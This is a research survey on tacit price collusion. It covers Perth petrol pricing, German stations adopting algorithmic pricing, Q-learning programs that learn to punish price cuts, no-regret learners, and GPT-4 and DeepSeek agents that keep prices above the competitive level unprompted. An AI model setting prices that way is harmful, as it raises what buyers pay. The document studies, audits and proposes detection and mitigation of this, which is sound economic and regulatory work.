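In March 2010 BP skipped its Wednesday rise for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The next week Caltex, Woolworths and Coles raised theirs on Thursday, while BP went back to leading on Wednesday with only some of its stations. About ten weeks later BP skipped another Wednesday. This time Caltex raised its prices on Thursday, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday, so BP resumed leading. When BP repeated the experiment in 2011, its rivals raised their prices on Thursday without a leader. BP stopped leading altogether in August 2012, and the Thursday jumps continued.

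BP also led its rivals to cut prices by exactly 2 cents a day between jumps. It tried this in spring 2009 and returned to it in March 2010. By January 2012, about nine in ten BP, Woolworths and Coles stations and two-thirds of Caltex's were following the pattern. Such a simple rule made cheating easy to recognise, because a 4-cent cut, which was ambiguous when daily cuts varied, now stood out.

The rule also tied the whole week's prices to Thursday's. BP could raise everyone's margins by starting from a higher price, and between March 2010 and July 2012 it increased its Wednesday margin from 14.2 to 17 cents. Cheating would have been tempting at that margin. Byrne and de Roos cite estimates that a 1 per cent price cut raises a station's sales by around 20 per cent. If petrol cost 140 cents, a station with a margin of 17 cents could have cut its price by another 2 cents, sold about 29 per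 cent more and earned 13 per cent more that day.

Perth's average margin rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Margins were rising in other Australian cities too, but relative to them, Perth's rose by 1 to 3.5 cents, or 19 to 64 per cent, depending on the period and the weeks included. Byrne and de Roos can't rule out that the firms also talked to one another.

Perth gives better evidence of how firms learned to coordinate than of what deterred them from cheating. After 2012, for example, a station that charged 2 cents too much on Thursday tended to correct the mistake by cutting its price by 4 cents on Friday, which put it back on the usual path without penalising anybody. Severe penalties would be rare whether the threat of them worked or there was no such threat.

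The once-a-day rule may have helped the firms even though it slowed their responses. According to UNSW Business School's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne thinks Perth's firms coordinated faster than Melbourne's because they couldn't bargain over what time of day each would change its prices. In Melbourne that dispute lasted nearly five years. *Negotiating Coordination*, a study of hourly petrol prices, describes how repeated price wars during this transition both enforced the emerging pattern and showed firms what their rivals would accept. Margins eventually rose by 30 per cent, and the change led to a federal antitrust case.

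Faster information doesn't always raise prices either. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found that competition softened when one petrol retailer lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices after another antitrust case. They argue that a firm that can't follow every move is committed to its own price, which gives its rivals less reason to cut theirs. The incentive condition doesn't capture this effect, because in it a faster response only strengthens the threat of punishment.

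### Germany: when both stations use software

German stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, and pricing software that could use the data became widely available in 2017. No public record shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov's (2023) summary of their study lists four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. The study counted a station as an adopter if the largest sudden changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

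Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that affect their margins, such as having better managers. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head offices may have helped pay for the software. By this method, it estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. The effect was much stronger where a station had local competitors, which suggests that the software did more than forecast demand.

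In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing, and then by almost 40 per cent. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) report that margins in two-station markets did not change if only one station adopted. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 per cent, but only after about a year. Each station also became more likely to answer its rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to answer a price rise. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

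*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites a still earlier draft, in which the increase for pairs was 28 per cent, and concludes that the results strongly suggest the programs adapted to collude. This could explain the year's delay, because the programs would have had to learn from experience that undercutting doesn't pay, and simulated programs also need long training before they settle on a response to price cuts. But managers may instead have taken a year to trust the software with higher prices, or suppliers may have improved it in the meantime.

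The evidence is also partly circular. A faster response to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters, so we would expect adopters to respond faster. But this circularity can't explain why they became quicker to follow price cuts but not rises, or why margins increased.

Alternatively, neighbouring stations may have used the same program. Software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany (Harrington 2024). A supplier that served neighbouring stations might write a rule that suits them both, so neither program would need to learn to retaliate. Assad and colleagues couldn't see which program each station had bought, and they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the firms.

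### When is matching a price cut enough?

Matching is the clearest response in the German data, and it is a weaker penalty than a price war. Suppose the two stations each sell 100 litres an hour at a margin of 12 cents. If one cuts its price by a cent and has all the customers for an hour, it earns €22 instead of €12. Once its rival matches the cut, it earns €11 an hour, only €1 less than under collusion. The lower price would have to last ten hours to cancel the gain, whereas a price war with prices at cost would cancel it in 50 minutes.

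Small cuts are the hardest to deter by matching. A half-cent cut gains €11 in the first hour and costs 50 cents an hour afterwards, so the matched price would have to last 22 hours to cancel the gain. Faster matching shortens the time needed. If the rival matches the one-cent cut within five minutes, the gain is only 83 cents, and 50 minutes at the lower price is enough.

Deterrence also depends on whether the rival follows price rises. If it follows them at once, matching cuts does not deter cheating, as in the earlier example of the firm that charged €19.99. If the rival stays at the lower price, the cheat is stuck there too, because it would lose all its customers by raising its price alone. The German stations became quicker to match cuts but not rises, so a matched cut can last long enough to hurt the cheat.

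In Harrington's price-leadership model, described earlier, each seller expects the others to match its price from then on, and the price they settle on approaches the monopoly price as δ approaches 1. Stations that respond within minutes could therefore collude almost perfectly by matching alone if matched cuts were permanent, but in Perth a matched cut would last at most until the next Thursday.

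Matching a rival's price cut has one advantage over a harsher penalty. The threat is easy to believe because a station will usually want to match anyway. If all its customers have gone across the road, matching the lower price wins half of them back. But a station that is simply competing would be expected to match too. The German data can't be used to tell whether matching was a penalty or ordinary competition unless they show what the stations would have done if a rival had kept undercutting them.

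## Self-taught pricing programs: does the learned price war deter cheating?

Researchers can rerun a simulated market to see what a seller would have done if its rival had kept undercutting it, which they can't do with a real one such as the German petrol market. They train two pricing programs against each other, force one to cut its price, and look up how the other responds to every possible price. In the best-known experiment, the other program cut its price too, and both then went back to the old high price. The programs seemed to have taught themselves to punish cheating. Later researchers have reproduced this pattern, but they disagree about whether it makes cheating unprofitable.

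### How a program learns to set prices

Most of this research uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in (a state) and a column for each price it can charge. Each cell contains an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from charging that price in that state and the best-looking prices from then on. Nobody tells the program how buyers behave or what its rival is planning. It charges a price, sees its profit and the new state, and corrects the cell it has just used:

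$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here s is the state, a is the price charged, π is the profit, and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets the weight given to the latest experience.

Suppose there are only two prices, a competitive 1.47 and a monopoly 1.93. Each seller earns 0.338 a period if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 0.368 and the other 0.118. Let α be 0.15 and δ be 0.95. The program's starting value for each price is the discounted profit from always charging it against a rival that picks prices at random, which is 5.91 for the low price and 4.56 for the high one.

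Both sellers charged the high price last time, and by chance both do so again. The program earns 0.338, and the best value in the next state is 5.91, so its estimate for the high price becomes 0.85 × 4.56 + 0.15 × (0.338 + 0.95 × 5.91), or about 4.76. No other estimate changes. The low price still has the higher estimate, and the program would need many more rounds like this before it chose the high price other than by chance.

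A program that always chose the best-looking price would learn nothing about the other prices, so it sometimes picks one at random. It does this constantly at first, then less and less often. In the main version of the experiment described next, the chance of a random price is still 67 per cent after 100,000 periods, but only about 2 per cent after a million.

Under fairly general conditions, a single program learning in a stable environment will eventually find the best prices. This isn't guaranteed when two programs learn at once, because each one's environment includes a rival whose pricing keeps changing.

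### The forced price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two such programs compete, each choosing among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each unit cost 1 to make, and the products differed a little, so a price cut won over only some of the rival's customers. The programs remembered only the last pair of prices, so each had 225 states and a table of 3,375 cells. The discount factor was 0.95. In each of 1,000 sessions, the programs played until neither had changed its preferred price in any state for 100,000 periods.

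On average, the sellers ended up with 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competition. Other settings for learning and exploration gave between 70 and 90 per cent. Adding a third seller reduced the figure to 64 per cent, and a fourth to 56. None of the programs had instructions to collude or any way to communicate except through their prices.

The programs seemed to collude only where the threat of punishment could deter cheating. In this market, the grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least about 0.4. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, much of which could come from the coarseness of the price grid. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish cheating, also gained little.

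To test whether the programs punished cheating, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair had settled, then forced one program to undercut for a single period at the price that would earn it the most in that period. Both programs then went back to following their own tables. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then returned to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. Cheating reduced a program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and more than 95 per cent of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

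This looks like a mild stick-and-carrot punishment. Prices stayed above the competitive level of 1.47 even at their lowest, and they recovered gradually. The grim trigger never appeared, probably because one random experiment during training would have started a price war that the programs could not easily end.

Calvano and colleagues gave two further reasons to think the programs had learned to penalize price cuts. After a small forced cut, both prices fell below the level of the cut before recovering, which would be odd if the programs were simply returning to their earlier prices. The learning settings that produced the harshest responses also produced the highest profits.

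### Patterns that look like punishment

A price can fall and recover without a scheme that deters cheating. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) showed this in *Artificial Collusion* with an example in which two sellers, A and B, choose between a high and a low price according to fixed rules.

| What happened last period | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both charged the high price | High | High |
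| Only A undercut | Low | Low |
| Only B undercut | High | High |
| Both charged the low price | High | High |

If someone forces A to undercut for one period, both charge the low price in the next and then return to the high one. With the profits in the two-price example above, A gains 0.030 at once and loses 0.115 a period later, so the cut is unprofitable for any δ above about 0.27. This pair would pass the forced-cut test, but its high price is not an equilibrium, because B could undercut in every period without any response from A and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.338.

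Forcing B to cut instead would have exposed this particular pair, but a seller can cheat in many ways besides cutting its price once and then going back to its old rule, and any of them might be profitable.

den Boer and colleagues also trained Q-learning programs on the two-price market, which is small enough to list every possible pair of strategies. About 43 per cent of their simulations ended in an equilibrium with some form of punishment, usually one in which both sellers charge the low price once after a deviation and then forgive. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so many of the high prices had no such equilibrium behind them. These proportions may not carry over to a market with 15 prices, where there are far too many strategies to list.

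Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that a price war also followed when they forced one program to raise its price. A seller that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival, so the rival has no obvious reason to punish it. Some programs even settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished departures from them.

This does not rule out a penalty scheme. The stick-and-carrot scheme in the quantity-setting duopoly also responds to any departure from the agreement, whether or not it hurt anyone. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) replied similarly in *Algorithmic collusion* that even the grim trigger punishes price rises. But they admitted it was puzzling that programs would learn by trial and error to punish price rises, since the programs don't understand the game and have nothing to gain from such punishment.

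### Testing every way to cheat

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same 15-price market and then switched off learning, which left each program as a fixed table. The pairs charged about 1.775 on average, or about 0.67 on the collusion index, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

The original result held up. After one program was forced to cut its price for one period, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and 98 per cent of the pairs returned to their old prices or price cycle. The cut raised profit by an average of 0.035 at once but reduced later profit by 0.208, and it was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs.

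Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then let the cheating seller choose any plan. Its frozen partner sets each price by a fixed rule based on both sellers' prices in the previous period. The cheating seller therefore faces only 225 situations, and a computer can calculate the exact best price in each, accounting for every later reaction. This tests the full incentive condition because it allows for the best way of cheating instead of only the most obvious one.

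On average, the best plan earned a program 17.5 per cent more than it was getting from collusion. The median gain was 16.2 per cent and the largest was 93.7 per cent. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already earning as much as they could, and only one pair consisted of two such programs. The programs' threats deterred a seller from cutting its price once and then behaving as before, but almost never deterred it from cheating in the most profitable way.

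The best plans gain 17.5 per cent on average, which is surprisingly large. Two sellers that both charge 1.775 earn about 0.322 each, and a seller that undercut a partner that never reacted would earn only about 11 per cent more. Some of the best plans therefore probably do more than avoid retaliation. They may lead the partner into states where its table happens to set a higher price than usual.

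The programs miss these opportunities because of how they explore. As random prices become rarer, a pair spends nearly all its time at or near its usual prices. Cells for other states keep their starting values or are based on a few visits, most of which happened while the partner was still experimenting and behaved differently. A program can therefore learn that a single price cut ends badly but have no reliable estimate of what would happen if it kept cutting.

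In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove that prices can stay high after exploration stops simply because the programs never learned that undercutting is profitable. This can happen if both programs charge the high price throughout the exploration phase. The same mechanism can keep prices at the competitive level. The proof relies on one very unlikely sequence of choices, so it shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is common. They also work out which tables would produce a grim trigger. In theory, then, high prices can result from either real penalties or a failure to learn, and only inspecting the tables can show which.

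### What the programs failed to learn

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each frozen program with a partner that played the grim trigger. The partner started at the collusive price and would have stayed there as long as the program did. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut the partner, which set off a permanent price war, and these programs never went back to cooperating.

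A seller that understood threats would not have cheated. But the programs had never played against this partner and could not learn during the test, so the result is better evidence of whether they could apply what they had learned to a new partner than of whether their original partners deterred them.

The programs' tables had room for a clear penalty rule even though they stored only one period, so their size does not explain why the programs failed to learn one. To test this, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two penalty schemes by hand in tables of the same size, and both worked as intended. The first charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was too low, and otherwise cooperated. When a rival undercut for five periods, it punished for five periods and then cooperated again. The second was a grim trigger, which used its own low price as a record that a price war was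 under way.

Other results in the audit are weaker evidence against a penalty. In 89 per cent of pairs, the programs would return to the same prices from any of the 225 states, so their recovery after a forced price cut was inevitable. (Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92 per cent of their sessions and took it as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation.) A forced price rise also led the rival to cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as Epivent and Lambin had reported. But a well-designed stick-and-carrot strategy, which does deter cheating, also returns to collusion from any state and reacts to price rises. The best-response calculation is stronger evidence because it measures deterrence directly.

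The programs might not have finished learning, because the audit trained each pair for two million periods, with a fresh random start every 10,000, and did not wait for their choices to stabilise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs without restarts until they met the original stopping rule.

| Test | 1,024 pairs, fixed training time | Five pairs, original stopping rule |
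|---|---|---|
| A one-period cut is unprofitable | 92% of pairs | 5 of 5 |
| The program undercuts a grim-trigger partner | 77% of programs | 4 of 5 |
| Average gain from the best plan | 17.5% | 10.4% |

The gain from cheating shrank but did not disappear. Five pairs are too few to estimate the typical reduction, and this part of the audit most needs repeating on a larger scale.

The result also seems to conflict with the 2020 experiment. That experiment reported that in about half the sessions both programs were playing a best response at the prices they actually charged, and that programs lost only 0.2 per cent on average by not playing one. The audit found one such pair in 1,024. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier figure measured what a program could gain by changing one price and then returning to its own table.

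If so, the two findings may be compatible, because small gains add up. At a δ of 0.95, a plan that gains nothing at its first step and 0.9 per cent of total discounted profit at each later step gains about 17 per cent altogether. But the 2020 paper describes a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which sounds much like the audit's test. Calvano and colleagues have published their code, so someone could resolve this by calculating the best plan against each program in the original sessions.

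### New partners

These programs apparently can't use what they have learned about punishing cheating with a new partner, as a human cartel member could in another cartel. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen programs with partners from other training runs, the average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 over 2,000 matches. In 7 per cent of the matches, prices were below the competitive level. Even when both programs had previously settled on the same price, the index fell to 0.138. Each had learned a way of returning to that price that worked with its original partner but not with a new one.

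Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had found the same problem in 2022 in a version with 20 prices. Programs from training runs that differed only in their random numbers returned to roughly competitive prices when paired with each other. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the three researchers attributed this to overfitting: each program had adapted too closely to its training partner. Collusion became more robust when each program could remember only its own last price. A frozen program of that kind cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so retaliation cannot have kept those prices high.

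Calvano and colleagues had also paired trained programs with new partners in 2020, but they let the programs keep learning. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20, and the researchers concluded that coordination was almost completely specific to the pair. The gain then rose again, even though the programs no longer tried random prices. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than the original pairs. The programs returned to their original level of collusion when the researchers let them try random prices again.

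Changing the partners therefore interrupts collusion but does not prevent it. How long the interruption lasts depends on how often prices change, since the rematched programs needed tens of thousands of periods to recover. 40,000 periods would take about four and a half years if the programs changed their prices every hour, but about four weeks if they changed them every minute.

Den Boer and colleagues think the programs take too long to learn to collude for the original result to be relevant to real firms. At a δ of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, and the programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to start colluding reliably. A firm that discounted its profits at that rate would never adopt such a program in order to collude. The journal version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the two firms would have to start the same method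 at the same moment with the same settings and price lists, which suggests they would need an explicit agreement.

This criticism is less damaging if a firm trains its program in a simulation before using it to set real prices. Calvano and colleagues raised this possibility, but their rematching results suggest that much of the training would be wasted. To avoid this, a firm would have to simulate its actual rival quite accurately.

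### The case for genuine collusion

In their 2023 reply to critics, Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine collusion, in which a program keeps its price high because undercutting would bring retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which it has not learned that undercutting would raise its profit. They argued that the way a program explores determines which kind it learns.

One study compared two ways of exploring prices in a market where the sellers' products were identical. Programs that experimented at random charged roughly competitive prices when they had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. When they had a memory and gave future profits enough weight, they earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit. Other programs began with far too optimistic estimates and tried each price until it earned less than expected. Their prices stayed high even when they gave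 future profits so little weight that no threat could have deterred cheating, and even when they had no memory and so could not punish it.

Forcing programs to cut their prices led to the same conclusion. The patient programs that had experimented at random responded with a price war, while the optimistic ones without memory or patience did not. Calvano and colleagues concluded that random exploration produces genuine collusion.

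The audit does not really address this argument, because it tested only one discount factor, 0.95. If ignorance alone caused the programs' high prices, it is hard to see why those prices would depend so much on patience. Patience affects how fast Q-learning learns as well as how much a threat is worth, but the effect on learning speed seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Both sides may be partly right. During training, a program's random price cuts provoke retaliation, and if the program is patient, the later losses teach it to stop cutting. The penalty then does affect the price. But the program learns about only the simplest kind of cheating, so the price survives partly because of the threat and partly because neither program finds a better way around it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept something close to this, calling the deterrence incomplete but not claiming that retaliation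 plays no stabilising role.

### Training retaliation away

If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, a regulator might want programs that cannot learn to retaliate. Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, propose a way to train such programs. They assume that colluding programs follow one of Abreu's penal codes, with a planned penalty for each seller that deviates. They state that this is a modelling assumption based on the 2020 experiment. The audit, published a month later, calls that assumption into question.

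Their method has two parts. During training, it deducts a charge from a program's profit if the program behaves differently after its rival has cheated than after its rival has cooperated. (In the experiments, a price counts as cheating if it is below the median of recent prices.) The charge is a factor λ times the difference in behaviour, which ranges from 0, when the program chooses its prices in the same way in both cases, to 1, when the prices it sets in the two cases never overlap.

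In the 15-price market, λ = 0.05 had little effect, 0.1 reduced collusion somewhat, and 0.2 was enough for the full method to nearly eliminate it. These results fit the incentive condition. Moving from competition to monopoly raises each seller's profit by about 0.115 a period, so at λ = 0.2 a program whose behaviour changed completely after cheating would lose more than it could gain from colluding.

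Even with the charge for retaliating, two programs could both learn to set the monopoly price whatever happened. Neither would then retaliate, so neither would incur the charge. Sivachandran and Paleja therefore also train the programs on invented experiences in which they undercut a rival that does not respond, to teach them that cheating is profitable.

With both parts in use and λ at 0.2, the programs' share of the extra monopoly profit fell from 88 per cent to 0.3 per cent. The charge alone reduced it only partly, and the invented experiences alone left it almost unchanged. If retaliation alone held prices up, the charge should have been enough, and if ignorance alone did, the invented experiences should have been enough. The need for both fits the view that the programs rely on a mixture of retaliation and ignorance, though the invented experiences may also fail on their own because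 real retaliation keeps contradicting them.

The method also worked when firms chose quantities, when there were three sellers and λ was 0.5, and when the programs used neural networks instead of tables. Its mathematical guarantee covers only two sellers and only the removal of punishment, not the return of competitive prices. If the charge works, it makes a program less profitable, so a seller would have little reason to use it unless the law required it.

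### A test for a particular pair of programs

A competition authority that could obtain two sellers' pricing programs could test their strategies directly, whereas it must guess at the strategies of human managers. It could freeze one program, calculate the most profitable response to it, and compare that profit with what the other seller earns by continuing as before. It would then repeat the test with the roles reversed.

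At a supracompetitive price, at least one seller can gain today by changing its price. If no plan earns that seller more in the long run than complying, the rival's response must cancel the gain, so the threat deters cheating. Otherwise, something other than the threat is keeping the price high. Forcing a one-period price cut cannot replace this test, because it tries only one of a very large number of plans.

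A program in commercial use may be too complicated for an exact calculation. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* suggests training a new program against a frozen copy of it to see whether the new one can learn to exploit it. In the study's simulations it could, unless the frozen program was pricing competitively, and the strategy it learned was more complex than a single price cut. The study treats successful exploitation as a sign of collusion, while under the incentive condition it means that the penalty is too weak. Both can be true, because a program can price well above the competitive level without punishing cheating enough to deter it. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, because the new program might just have been a poor learner.

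The authority would also need to know whether the real program keeps learning, because a plan that beats a frozen rival may stop working once the rival adapts. At a δ of 0.95 this would hardly matter if the rival took tens of thousands of periods to adapt, since the cheat would already have collected nearly all of its discounted gain. But if the sellers change their prices every minute, tens of thousands of periods is only a few weeks, and profits a few weeks from now are worth almost as much as profits today. The test should then leave the rival's learning on, because slow learning could deter cheating even where the frozen table does not.

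## High prices without threats: learning rules and language models

The self-taught programs retaliated against price cuts, but the retaliation was rarely enough to deter the most profitable ways of cheating. Some sellers keep prices high without retaliating at all. Sometimes none of them has discovered that undercutting is profitable, but prices can also stay high when each seller's pricing rule is the best reply to the other's.

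### A learner and a seller that never reacts

Suppose a seller looks back over its sales and works out what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. If the best fixed price would have earned more than it actually made, the shortfall is its regret. Let $p_t$ be its price on day t, $r_t$ its rival's price, and π(p, r) its profit. Its regret after T days is

$$\max_{p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p,r_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\pi(p_t,r_t).$$

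A no-regret rule sets prices so that the seller's average regret per day shrinks towards zero, whatever the rival does. Under a stricter no-swap-regret rule, the seller also couldn't have gained by always replacing one of its prices with another, for example by charging €14 on every day it charged €15. If both sellers use no-swap-regret rules, prices end up competitive.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, studied what happens when only one of two sellers uses a no-regret rule. The other can draw its price at random with the same odds each day, and because it ignores everything its rival has done, it can't threaten that rival.

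The two firms in the first example have costs of €10 a unit and together sell ten units a day at any price up to €20. Suppose the fixed seller is equally likely to charge any price from €10 to €20 each day. The learner will settle on €15. At that price it wins the market on half of all days and earns €50 on each of them, an average of €25 a day. At €14 it would win 60 per cent of the time but average only €24. The fixed seller wins on the other days, at an average price of €12.50. Buyers therefore pay €13.75 on average, although competition would have brought the price down to €10.

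The fixed seller can do better by choosing the odds more carefully. It charges €20 on 37 per cent of days. On the rest it picks a price between €13.68 and €20, with odds set so that its overall chance of charging more than €10 + m is 3.68/m. The learner then averages €36.80 a day at any price in that range. At €15 it wins 74 per cent of the time and earns €50 when it does, while just below €20 it wins 37 per cent of the time and earns almost €100 when it does. A tiny extra chance of €20 makes the learner settle just below €20. The fixed seller also averages about €36.80 a day, and buyers pay €17.36 on average, which is 74 per cent of the way from cost to the monopoly price.

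Neither firm can gain much by switching to another rule. The learner already charges the best price against fixed odds. The fixed seller could make nearly €100 today by slightly undercutting the learner, but if it did this every day, the learner would lower its price too. Against a no-swap-regret learner, no other plan, even one with threats, would earn the fixed seller noticeably more in the long run.

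This is close to the incentive condition, because the fixed seller passes up profit today to keep its rival's price high later. But the learner lowers its price only when a lower price would have earned it more. Unlike firms in a stick-and-carrot scheme, it never gives up profit to hurt its rival.

High prices don't depend on getting the odds exactly right. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if one seller has no regret and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both get some fixed share of the monopoly profit, however small the price steps. The proof guarantees only a tiny share, just under 1 per cent for the seller that prices at random. The 74 per cent figure comes from calculating the best fixed plan for up to 200 possible prices.

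The model has only two sellers, with equal costs and a fixed number of sales to share. Each day, both sellers see the price their rival charged and the odds it used to pick that price. Profits in the distant future count as much as today's, and the learner never changes its rule. A seller that discounted the future might prefer to undercut while the learner was still adjusting. The result extends to markets where some buyers stay with the more expensive seller, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price.

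### Learners whose mistakes coincide

Unlike the sellers in that example, the programs that Banchio and Mantegazza studied in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) make mistakes, and they make them together. Like a Q-learning program, each one updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged.

The two-price market from the last section shows how this can go wrong. Suppose both programs start with the low price, which earns each of them 0.223. Their estimates of its profit fall towards that figure at about the same speed, so both switch to the high price at about the same time and earn 0.338 each. Each program then compares 0.338 with 0.223, when it should compare it with the 0.368 it could earn by undercutting. A program that also calculated what its other prices would have earned would not make this error. The learners in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model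 do calculate this, so coinciding mistakes can't explain their result.

Such coincidences seem to be uncommon among standard learning rules. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven of these rules in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 pairings. Two of the three exceptions involved UCB, a rule that makes optimistic estimates of the profit from prices it has rarely tried. Two copies of UCB kept the price at 93 per cent of the maximum. They may have been trying the same prices at the same time. Identical programs that use no randomness always do this, so they never test what undercutting would earn.

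### What language models write about price wars

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can set prices without first training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. Each copy received prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. It was not told how demand worked or that its rival was a program. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion or retaliation.

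The researchers compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the model "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times for 300 periods. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the first version led to much higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to a monopolist's. The second version's remark about lower prices gave the models no new information, since models given the first version consistently answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more. The latest version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

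Fish and colleagues searched the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans to find out why the models kept prices high. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from models given the first version of the instructions.

The researchers then tested whether such sentences affected the price. They went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, compared with a monopoly margin of about 0.92. The increase was 0.058 for models with the second version and 0.020 for models with the first, perhaps because those with the first were already inclined to avoid price wars.

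Deleting the old notes could have caused some of this increase. But prices fell when the researchers inserted sentences about undercutting in the same way, so the content evidently mattered. The effect is small, and it shows only that the models responded to a written worry about price wars. It does not show whether their rivals would have started one. Fish and colleagues also find that a model tended to lower its price after its rival had done so and to keep it lower for several periods, especially with the first version of the instructions. This pattern is consistent with punishment, but also with ordinary price matching.

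### Patience, data and the number of sellers

If threats keep prices high, language models should collude less when they care less about the future or when rivals can't see them cheat. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* extends the incentive condition to a seller whose rival notices cheating with probability ρ:

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^D-\pi^C}{(\pi^D-\pi^C)+\rho\,(\pi^C-\pi^N)}.$$

In the two-firm example this becomes 1/(1 + ρ). A firm that is certain to be caught needs a δ of 0.5, and one with a 50% chance of being caught needs 0.67.

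The experiments used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download, in the same market as before. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods, and a run ended early once the sellers' prices had stayed close together for 100 periods. Each model's instructions specified what discount factor to use. Sellers labeled "short-sighted" in the table had a δ of 0, and the others had a δ of 0.95.

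| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two short-sighted models | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient models, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient model and a trained Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

These results fit the theory. In one run with unequal data, the seller that had no data on its rival's prices stayed at 1.60, and the other responded by settling at 1.55.

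The effect of adding sellers is harder to interpret because the study compares every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. The next table instead compares prices with the competitive and monopoly prices for each market.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
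| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

The group of three sellers settled on exactly the monopoly price, which may be a coincidence, since 2.00 is also an obvious round number. The group of four took more than twice as long to settle. The group of five never settled, so the last row uses the lowest price in the final period. The five still seem to collude, but more weakly.

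A smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini gives a reason to doubt that the models were weighing threats at all. Two short-sighted copies charged about 1.05, far below the competitive price of 1.47. No seller gains by pricing that low, however little it values future profit. The models may have been following the textbook lesson that competition drives the price down to cost. That lesson does not apply in this market because the products differ.

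In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied which program a firm would choose when its rival was also choosing one. They trained programs of several types, matched them with unfamiliar partners for a limited time, and let firms choose both a program and how quickly it should adapt. When the firms had equal costs, Q-learning, UCB and language models each had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Unequal costs and shorter matches each made collusion much weaker among Q-learning programs.

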